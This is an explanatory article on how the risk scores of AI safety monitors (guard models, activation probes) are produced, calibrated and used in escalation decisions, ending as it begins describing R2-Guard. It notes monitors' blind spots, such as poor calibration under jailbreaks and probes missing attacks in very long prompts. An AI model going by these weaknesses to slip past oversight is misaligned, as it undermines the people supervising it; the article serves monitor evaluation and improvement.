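# Exact probabilistic reasoning and the trustworthiness of AI safety monitors' risk estimates

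## What a monitor's score says and when it is a probability

A safety monitor is a system that examines the inputs, outputs, actions or internal states of an AI system for signs of harm. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). A monitor typically gives each case a number, called a risk score, and somebody has to decide whether to let the case pass, block it, or escalate it to a more expensive check, such as a stronger model or a human reviewer. The score usually lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 sometimes does mean a 90% chance of harm, but often nothing about how the score was produced guarantees this.

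Researchers have tried to make monitors' risk scores more reliable with tools from probability theory. Tractable probabilistic models quickly compute exact answers to certain questions about a distribution. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set thresholds that keep the error rate within a chosen limit under stated conditions, and Bayesian methods weigh competing hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence. How much these methods help depends on what kind of number the score is and what kind the person acting on it needs.

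### Where the number comes from

The simplest monitors are text classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to score a text for one or more kinds of harm. OpenAI offers developers one that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment or self-harm, and describes the number as the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. Earlier wording, preserved in a forum thread titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, added that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI now advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that those policies may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* uses the word probability. Google's filters give each response one score for how likely it is to be harmful and another for how severe the harm would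 be, and sort each score into one of four levels from negligible to high.

A guard model is a monitor that is itself a language model. Its native output is text, so a score has to come from somewhere inside it. At each step a language model assigns a raw number, a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits u and s of the tokens "unsafe" and "safe" and apply a function called a softmax:

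p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

The score depends only on the gap between the two words' logits, and a gap of 2.2 gives a score of 0.9. This is the probability that the model would write "unsafe" next if it could write only those two words. Whether nine in ten texts with this score are harmful is a separate question that has to be tested empirically.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations, its internal numbers, as input instead of text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe reduces the activations to one number x and applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which gives a number between 0 and 1. This output may approximate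 a probability, because training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty whose average is lowest when the output equals the true frequency of harm among cases with the same input. A flexible enough probe with enough data should therefore come close to that frequency. But it would be the frequency in the training mixture, which developers assemble by hand and which usually contains far more attacks than real traffic.

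A developer can also ask a language model to write down a number. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They asked it for a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 100 on texts from nine safety test sets. With the model's reasoning switched off and the threshold set so that at most 1% of harmless texts raised an alarm, token probabilities caught 30.6% of the harmful texts and written numbers caught 10.0%, although the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly. The written numbers probably did worse because they were coarse. A model that writes only 90, 95 or 100 leaves few places to put a threshold. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted between 1 and 13 usable levels across 25 pairings of a model with a question-answering or inference dataset. They also warn that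 confidence in a verdict can be mistaken for the probability of harm. A model that answers "safe" with 95% confidence has given a harm probability of 0.05, which an operator could wrongly log as 0.95.

Scores change again when the monitor reasons before giving its verdict. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the probability that a model gave to "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned its way to the wrong answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons about text and images were at 0 or 1, so they added little to its verdicts.

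### Ranking and calibration

A monitor's score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well the score ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, whatever its numerical values. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the score is perfectly calibrated, a fifth of the cases that get 0.2 turn out harmful. The following invented example has 1,000 cases in three groups, and two monitors that sort them in the same order.

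| Group | Cases | Harmful | Observed frequency | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 800 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Looks doubtful | 150 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Looks dangerous | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The usual summary of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and both monitors rank the cases in the same order, so it is 0.91 for both. An operator with time to review exactly 50 cases would pick the same 50 with either monitor. But an operator who wants to know how many harmful cases go undetected among the ordinary-looking ones would get the correct estimate of 8 from A and a far too high estimate of 240 from B.

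A high AUROC can also mislead about ranking itself, because it averages over every possible threshold and an operator uses only one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a probe's score could predict if an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result the agent had just read. Each case had ten sampled attempts. The AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

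### Scoring the scores

The oldest way of grading probability forecasts is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. With sᵢ for the score of case i and yᵢ equal to 1 if the case was harmful and 0 if not, it is the mean squared difference over n cases:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. To see why it rewards honest numbers, take a group of cases in which the true frequency of harm is q and the monitor gives every case the score s. A fraction q of the cases contributes (1 − s)² and the rest contributes s², so the average is

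q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected penalty is lowest when s = q. A penalty whose expected value is minimised by the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Cross-entropy is another example. The two terms on the right correspond to the two virtues. The first, the calibration loss, is zero when the score matches the frequency. The second, the refinement loss, depends only on how well the score separates cases into groups with frequencies near 0 or 1. DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general divide this way, a result described in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). In the example above, both monitors have a refinement loss of 0.040. Monitor A has no calibration loss, so its Brier score is also 0.040, while B's calibration loss of 0.107 brings its score to 0.147.

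Much recent work on machine learning uses a different measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins of similar scores, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the observed frequency of harm, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the ECE with ten bins of equal width. Monitor A has an ECE of 0, and monitor B has an ECE of 0.32.

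A third monitor, C, ignores its input and scores every case 0.078, the overall share of harmful cases. The mean score and observed frequency in its one bin are therefore equal, so its ECE is 0, the same as A's. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier with no discriminatory power can reach a perfect ECE, because ECE is not a proper scoring rule. C's Brier score is 0.072, which is much worse than A's but better than B's. That ranking is fair for the scores as they stand, but it would be a bad reason to choose C over B. A lookup table that replaces 0.30 with 0.01, 0.70 with 0.20 and 0.99 with 0.80 turns B into A. No table can make C distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, because C gives them all the same score.

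Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude from such cases that calibration measures should play no role in judging how good a system's probabilities are. They would keep these measures as a diagnostic tool for developers, who can add a correction step if calibration is poor. The diagnosis is also useful to a monitor's operator, who can remap scores bought from a vendor given enough labelled cases of its own. Tests of guard models have found considerable miscalibration.

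Even as a diagnosis, ECE fails to detect some errors that matter for rare harms. With ten equal bins, all scores from 0 to 0.1 fall into one bin, which in most deployments holds nearly all the traffic. A monitor that gives 0.001 to cases with a true frequency of 0.01 is off by a factor of ten, yet its ECE of 0.009 looks excellent. The version of ECE that Liu and colleagues and Na use has another problem, because it compares the model's confidence in its verdict with the verdict's accuracy. Suppose half the cases score 0.1 and turn out harmful 20% of the time, and the other half score 0.9 and are always harmful. The monitor understates harm by 0.1 everywhere. Its confidence in its verdicts is 0.9 throughout, and the verdicts are right 80% of the time in the first half and 100% in the second. Average accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero.

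### When a review is worth its cost

What a number has to be good for is the decision. Suppose that a review costs c, that it always catches the harm if there is any, and that missed harm costs L. Reviewing costs c for certain. Letting the case pass costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Review is the cheaper choice when pL > c, that is, when

p > c / L

With c = 1 and L = 500, the threshold is 0.002. Suppose a case's true chance of being harmful is 0.01 but the monitor's score is 0.001, so the case passes without review. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500 = 5, and a review would have cost 1, so the error costs 4 per case on average. Over 10,000 such cases, the operator saves 10,000 in reviews but loses, on average, 50,000 to 100 harmful cases. The opposite error, a score of 0.01 when the true chance is 0.001, costs 0.5 per case on average, because the operator spends 1 on a review to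 avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

The size of a numerical error has little to do with its cost. The mistake that cost 4 per case adds only 0.000081 to the Brier score. Scoring a case 0.04 when the true probability is 0.4 is a much larger error, but it changes nothing because both numbers are above the threshold for review. Ferrer and Ramos explain how this can happen. A proper scoring rule can be built from any cost function by taking the decision that would be best if the stated probability were correct, then charging its actual cost. General-purpose rules average these charges over many cost functions. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, so those near 0.002 barely affect it. An operator who knows c and L does better to measure the average cost of the monitor's decisions directly at the threshold those values determine.

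The rule extends to more realistic cases. If reviewers catch only a fraction r of the harm they see, the threshold for review rises to c/(rL), which doubles it to 0.004 at r = 0.5. If the operator may also block without review, and blocking a harmless case incurs a loss of B, then blocking beats reviewing once (1 − p)B < c. Review then makes sense only when p is between c/L and 1 − c/B, and the operator passes cases below that range and blocks those above it. Kramár and colleagues use a similar cascade, in which the probe decides cases with extreme scores and a language model handles those in the middle. Deployed escalation systems work in much the same way. The rule also requires a separate estimate of severity, because it depends on the product of probability and loss. In one of Google's settings, by contrast, the filter blocks when either the probability or the severity reaches a chosen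 level. It can therefore block both content with a tiny chance of a catastrophic outcome and content with a near-certain trivial one, even when expected losses don't justify doing so.

Developers can choose a cut-off without calibrated probabilities by testing candidates on labelled data. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation sets. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions that resemble attacks 2. These weights combine how bad each error is with how often each kind of traffic appears, and the developers set the first one high partly because attacks are so rare. If either factor changes, they have to repeat the search. With a calibrated probability, a change in c or L only requires dividing c by L again.

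### Base rates

Traffic does change, and the largest change usually comes at the start, when a monitor leaves a test set in which half the cases are harmful for a service in which hardly any are. The share of harmful cases is the base rate, here π. Bayes' rule gives its effect most simply in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds of harm given the score = [P(score | harmful) / P(score | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)]

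The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often this score occurs among harmful cases as harmless ones. It does not involve π, so if only the base rate differs between the test data and the service, one can divide out the old base-rate odds and multiply in the new ones.

Suppose a monitor gives a case a score of 0.9, calibrated on data in which half the cases are harmful. The odds given the score are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the base-rate odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In a service where one case in 1,000 is harmful, the base-rate odds are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 9/999 and the corrected probability is 9/1008, or about 0.9%. The case still deserves review, because 0.009 is above the threshold of 0.002. That threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.67. An operator who compared raw scores with 0.002 would send nearly everything to review.

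Neglecting this correction is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel (1980). It affects alarms as much as scores. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, uses the same rule to compute precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually malicious, at a deployment's base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through an example of 100,000 interactions, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of the other interactions makes 900 correct interventions and 990 mistaken ones, so its precision is 47.6%. If only 100 of the interactions were attacks, its precision would fall to 8%, while its AUROC would stay the same.

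Setting the posterior odds to 1 shows that a flag is right at least half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate of harm. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent re-arrest, stresses that this bound holds for any method, including human judgment. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the required ratio is 999, so a monitor that catches 90% of harm can raise false alarms on no more than 0.09% of harmless cases. This standard is demanding for automatic blocking and wrong for escalation. With an escalation threshold of 0.002, reviewing a borderline case is worthwhile even if 499 of every 500 such cases are harmless.

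The correction needs the base rate of the service, which nobody observes directly. The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates it from the share of cases that a monitor flags:

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases flagged, and specificity is the share of harmless cases not flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies the formula to a language model that checks the work of customer-transaction agents and catches only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If the model flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the specificity, which the study had to assume. The estimate depends even more on the assumed specificity when harms are rare. If the base rate is 0.001, the sensitivity 0.9 and the specificity 0.99, the monitor flags 1.089% of cases, nearly all of them harmless. Someone who assumed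 a specificity of 0.989 would then calculate a negative base rate.

The other condition is that harmful and harmless cases each keep their old distribution of scores, and only their proportions change. Real traffic may not meet this condition. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones. It raised false alarms on about 1% of ordinary short requests and 11% of innocent security questions. No single likelihood ratio fits all these cases, and adjusting π does not help the probe detect an attack hidden in a million tokens of code.

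The average of the scores a model writes also has a lower limit. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of a language model that reads police crash reports, gives this limit as δ(1 − w), where δ is the smallest positive number the model ever writes and w is the share of cases it scores as exactly zero. If the base rate is below the limit, the scores overstate the risk on average, however well they rank the cases. A model that writes whole percentages from 1 upwards has an average score of at least 0.01, which is at least ten times the true rate of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

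### Three meanings of "exact"

Researchers often promise exactness when they propose better risk estimates, but "exact" can describe a computation, an error rate or the risk itself.

An exact computation returns what a model implies, without sampling and with negligible rounding error. Tractable models can do this for questions that would otherwise require approximation. A guard model's softmax is exact in the same sense, which suggests that exactness alone does little to establish that a score is correct. Suppose a model combines two warning signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, at a base rate of one in 1,000. If its builder assumed that the signs occur independently among harmful cases and among harmless ones, the ratios multiply to 81 and the exact answer is 7.5%. If the second sign in fact only repeats the first, it adds no evidence and the right answer is 0.9%. The arithmetic is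 correct in both cases, so more computing power would not show which figure to use.

A guaranteed error rate applies to a procedure over many cases. Conformal prediction provides one without assuming that the underlying model is right, but it does assume exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration cases with new ones would not change their joint distribution. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) give the example of a patient with one of four diseases. An ordinary model may give disease B a probability of 75%, which is reliable only if the model's assumptions hold. A conformal predictor returns the set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level. They describe this as a 95% probability that the patient has B or D, but the guarantee is only that sets produced this way contain the right answer in at least 95% of cases on average, not that this probability holds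 for an individual patient. For patients of an unusual kind, the rate may be far lower.

The same mistake is easy to make with monitors. A threshold that misses 5% of harmful requests overall may miss none of 900 plainly worded requests but 50 of 100 disguised ones, so the chance of missing a disguised request is one half. Gao describes the limits of a closely related guarantee on false alarms. It applies to a new independent case from the same distribution as the calibration data, but not to each type of task separately. In the agent experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Even when a bound on false alarms holds, it does not limit how many harmful requests the monitor misses.

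The rule p > c/L requires the true probability of harm in the case at hand. Ferrer and Ramos observe that this probability is never available outside simulations, and they doubt that "the true distribution" is even a well-defined notion for real data. Each request arrives once and is either harmful or not, so an operator can only check the frequency of harm in a group of similar requests, and that frequency depends on the group. For example, attackers might send 2% of all requests for a certain piece of exploit code, but 30% of the requests that come from accounts with an earlier ban. Both frequencies can be correct, but a monitor that sees only the text can at best arrive at 2%, even when the request comes from a previously banned account.

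## Guard models tested for calibration

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues compared guard models' scores with observed frequencies on public test sets and found most of the models poorly calibrated. Later studies found the same problem, to varying degrees, in newer guards, general-purpose language models and activation probes. The usual remedy is to apply a simple correcting function to the monitor's score. This takes little computation and often improves calibration considerably, but it cannot make the monitor better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

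### Nine guards on twelve datasets

The nine guards included three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. All nine can judge a model's responses, and six can also judge users' prompts. Each guard has its own pair of label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no". Liu and colleagues took the larger of the two words' softmax probabilities as the guard's confidence in its verdict, and computed the ECE over 15 confidence bins.

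WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 0.144, and a guard called MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 0.114. The other guards' averages ranged from 0.161 to 0.285 on prompts and from 0.178 to 0.280 on responses. A guard's ECE also varied widely across test sets. WildGuard's was 0.044 on a set of 100 handwritten harmful prompts and 0.338 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI.

The study's first finding is that guards tend to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence but were right less often than that. Six of the nine guards were overconfident, while the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were miscalibrated but not overconfident. The Llama Guards mostly erred towards "safe". Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 50% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and flagged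 only 5% of the harmless ones. Confident misses are especially harmful in a system with escalation, because a case scored as clearly safe never reaches the second check.

Calibration was much worse under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On a set of these attacks from the HarmBench benchmark, the six guards that judge prompts had an average ECE of 0.51 on the prompts and 0.20 on the responses. WildGuard's ECE on the prompts was 0.349, even though its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harm caught, was 0.928. Prompt length does not seem to explain this, since three guards tested for it were no better calibrated on the shortest attacks than on the longest. Liu and colleagues suspect that attack prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do. If so, an operator whose system is under attack has some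 reason to trust a guard's score for the response more than its score for the prompt.

Third, calibration depends on which model wrote the response. One of HarmBench's own classifiers had an ECE of 0.030 on responses from Qwen and 0.301 on responses from Solar. These subsets have only 33 to 69 responses each, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples because chance moves the observed frequency in a bin away from the true one. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a wide gap, however. Liu and colleagues think that guards trained on responses from a single model generalise poorly. But WildGuard was trained on responses from many models, and its ECE still ranged from 0.092 to 0.373.

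Two small experiments suggest where some of the errors come from. When the whole input was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while one of the Aegis guards gave it 29.4%. These guards therefore favour one label even when the input has no content. In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the response with a space and had the guard classify only the response. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the user's prompt was harmless and 16% when it was harmful. A blank response is harmless either way, so the prompt was affecting the response's score.

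### Three corrections

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining. The corrections are easiest to compare in terms of z, the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". This difference equals the log-odds of the score, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0.

Temperature scaling replaces z with z/T. The developer chooses the temperature T to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled cases. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. No score crosses 0.5, so the guard's verdicts stay the same.

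Contextual calibration replaces z with z − z₀, where z₀ is the guard's value for an input without content, such as a single space. This is meant to remove the guard's initial bias toward one verdict, and it needs no labelled data. Batch calibration also subtracts a constant, but computes it from the guard's average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled real inputs. Both methods can change verdicts because they shift all scores in the same direction.

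These are the average ECEs on prompts:

| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

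Temperature scaling achieved little here, probably because of the data used to fit the temperatures. Liu and colleagues did not have labelled data for every test set, so they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of them harmless questions that sound dangerous, and applied it to all the test sets. On responses, this lowered average ECE for eight guards, by at most 0.033 each, but raised it for MD-Judge from 0.114 to 0.145. Fitting the temperature on 100 labelled cases from the training half of one dataset lowered Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's test prompts from 0.286 to 0.199, compared with 0.260 using the XSTest temperature.

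Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration when no labelled data are available. It looks like the best method for prompts partly because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, where any shift towards "unsafe" improves the ECE, whether or not it makes sense elsewhere. Without those two sets, contextual calibration no longer lowers the average ECE for Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 or Aegis Permissive. The effect is clearest for WildGuard, which rates a blank input as 99.5% safe, so the correction turns every score above 0.005 into a verdict of "unsafe". WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on the two all-harmful sets, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's dataset, where most prompts are harmless. On responses, contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse.

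Batch calibration raised the average ECE of all six guards on prompts. It removes a batch's average leaning as if it were bias, although the batch may simply contain more of one class. If every prompt in a batch is harmful, a good guard's average score is high, and the correction pushes the scores back down. Ordinary traffic would cause the opposite error. If a service's average score is 0.01 because nearly all requests are harmless, batch calibration would label every request scoring above 0.01 "unsafe".

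### General models and guards on the same items

Liu and colleagues tested only dedicated guards. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models alongside four guards, using about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety benchmarks. Each general-purpose model answered A to flag an item or B not to flag it, and Hu read its confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. On average, the models were 94% confident and 74% accurate.

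Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half. The last two columns of this table give the share of wrong verdicts without human review and the share among the items that remain after reviewers take the half with the lowest confidence.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Errors, no review | Errors, half reviewed |
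|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

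The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so every model was overconfident, most of them extremely. Using a single temperature for each model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This is far better than Liu and colleagues achieved, probably because Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on the same mixture of items.

The table also shows that ECE is a poor guide to a monitor's usefulness. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo start with the same ECE, but OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items, while Qwen misses fewer than a tenth. Having humans review the half of the items on which each model is least confident cuts Qwen's error rate by two thirds but OLMo's by less than a quarter, because OLMo is often as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Temperature scaling does not change the error columns.

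Hu also asked the models to write a confidence from 1 to 10. These written numbers were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but worse for identifying likely errors. An operator who chose between them by ECE would therefore pick the worse signal for deciding what to review.

The four guards did better on average than the general models, excluding the Ethics benchmark, which tests moral judgments the guards weren't built to make. All four raised fewer false alarms and had a lower ECE than the general models' average of 0.205. WildGuard had an ECE of 0.092 and missed 10.9% of harmful items, while an Aegis guard had an ECE of 0.076 and missed 16.7%. Both were trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks, which may make them look somewhat better than they are. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because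 its policy covers only four types of harm. A guard can be confident and correct under its own policy and still miss harms the operator cares about if the policy leaves them out.

Liu and colleagues urged developers to publish calibration results with every new guard, and some now do. *ProbGuard* (2026), for example, compares its method with 13 others by Brier score and ECE. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also changes what a guard learns. Its model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how probable if it were "safe", instead of predicting a label from the text. It uses the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities as z. In theory, this is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so the logistic function turns it into a probability of harm if half of all cases are harmful. For any other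 base rate, an operator could first add that rate's log odds to z. However, LLaDA-Guard only approximates the two likelihoods, by hiding a sample of the words and checking how well it can restore them under each label.

Across public test sets that Lek and colleagues kept out of training, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional guard. LLaDA-Guard also made fewer errors with confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard had slightly better discrimination, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.941 against 0.927. The two guards also differ in their base models and training data, so the gap in ECE does not measure the effect of the new training method alone. The results suggest that developers can improve calibration during training without giving up much discrimination.

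### Probes

Activation probes can err in the other direction. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, with labels from GPT-4o. For their three best probe designs, the share of conversations labelled high-stakes was mostly higher than the probe's score, so the probes understated the stakes relative to GPT-4o. Calibration was worst on a mental health dataset and a small set of doctor–patient dialogues. Most of the language models they tested for comparison were also poorly calibrated.

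The direction of this error depends on the test. McKenzie and colleagues balanced each dataset so that half of the conversations were high-stakes. In a service where only one conversation in 100 is high-stakes, the same scores would probably overstate the risk by a wide margin. They also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so the test contains few of the cases where a probe should give intermediate scores. Because of the miscalibration, they treated the median score, rather than 0.5, as the point of greatest uncertainty when deciding which cases to send to a larger model.

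A temperature cannot correct scores that are too low throughout, because it moves scores below 0.5 up and scores above 0.5 down. Platt scaling can, because it passes the score through a fitted logistic curve that usually has a shift as well as a slope. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any step function that never decreases, but it needs more data because it has to estimate the height of every step.

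*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on probes that predict whether a medical answer is correct. These probes work in the same way as probes that monitor for harm. Across 16 combinations of four language models and four writing styles, the average ECE was 0.341 for the raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression, which probably overfitted the roughly 100 statements available for calibration. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration.

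Some of the remaining ECE of 0.135 is likely to be noise, because the test half also held only about 100 statements. If 100 perfectly calibrated scores were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.1. A test of this size could therefore hardly have shown that any probe was well calibrated. An operator needs many more labelled cases to verify a correction than to fit one.

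### What rescaling leaves unrepaired

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression adjust each score using only the score itself, so they cannot rank a harmful case above a harmless one that scored higher. Isotonic regression can also lose information, because it gives all cases on the same step the same score. A shift or a new threshold could make OLMo flag more harmful cases, but it would also flag every harmless case that scored higher than those. The same adjustment also applies to every kind of content. OLMo's ECE was 0.039 on one of Hu's benchmarks and 0.446 on another, where it missed 94% of the harmful items, so no single temperature could have suited both.

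A correction also stops fitting when the traffic changes. Bayes' rule can adjust for a different base rate, but the scores themselves can shift as well. When Mishra and colleagues moved their probes to questions from a different medical exam, the AUROC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. The probes were then barely better than chance, and the best-calibrated score they could give would be close to the base rate for every case. The scores shifted even where the ranking held up better. For one language model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. Changes to the monitor's own prompt can have a similar effect. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on the Ethics benchmark rose from 3% to 73%.

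Finally, a correction can only match scores to the labels used to fit it. Hu had two other language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On one of them, Aegis, the two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less with the benchmark's own labels (0.68 and 0.61). Only about four or five items were in dispute, but a score calibrated to the benchmark's labels would be open to the same dispute. Likewise, if the stakes probes were perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.2 would mean that GPT-4o calls a fifth of such conversations high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues found substantial agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators, but they also describe the concept of high stakes as fuzzy and subjective.

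The case for rescaling is that it takes almost no effort and makes thresholds usable. Hu compares models by a weighted sum of false alarms and misses at a given base rate. If 1% of items are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the six models, at 0.15 per item in units of one false alarm. But a monitor that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of only 0.10. The comparison keeps every model at its default cut-off of 0.5, which is much too low for harm this rare. With scores calibrated on Hu's balanced items, the right cut-off can be calculated from the error weights and the base rate, and is about 0.91. For Gemma, whose fitted temperature is 6.2, this corresponds to a raw score of about 0.9999993, if the fit holds that far out. An operator is unlikely to guess that number, and one who set the raw cut-off at 0.91 would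 flag far too much.

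## R²-Guard and other monitors built on probabilistic circuits

Temperature scaling and similar corrections adjust one score at a time. A moderation service often has many scores for the same text, covering related categories such as self-harm and violence. For example, instructions for self-harm are always about self-harm, and anything that encourages self-harm is unsafe. Kang and Li (2024) proposed R2-Guard, a monitor that encodes these relationships as logical rules and combines the scores by exact probability calculations. They present it as the first guardrail for language models to use logical inference. Even when the calculations are exact, the result still depends on the input scores and rules.

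### Weighing possible worlds

R²-Guard starts with existing classifiers, which score a text for each harm category and for being unsafe overall. It then applies direct rules, which link a category to the verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe"), and indirect rules, which link categories to each other ("weapon usage implies violence"). Each rule has a weight that expresses its importance. The final version of the paper (Kang and Li, 2025) uses 35 direct and 17 indirect rules with scores from five classifiers.

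A Markov logic network turns the scores and rules into a probability. It considers every possible world, which here means every way of marking the n variables (the categories and "unsafe") as true or false. For a text x, each world μ gets a weight called a factor:

F(μ | x) = Πᵢ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[μ satisfies rule j])

Here pᵢ is the score of variable i, and μᵢ is 1 if that variable is true in the world and 0 if it is false. The product on the left is the world's probability if the variables were independent coin tosses with the classifiers' scores as their odds of landing heads. The exponential then multiplies this by exp(wⱼ) for every rule that the world satisfies. The probability that the text is unsafe is the share of the total weight that belongs to worlds where "unsafe" is true:

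P(unsafe | x) = Σ F(μ | x) over worlds with unsafe = 1, divided by Σ F(μ | x) over all worlds
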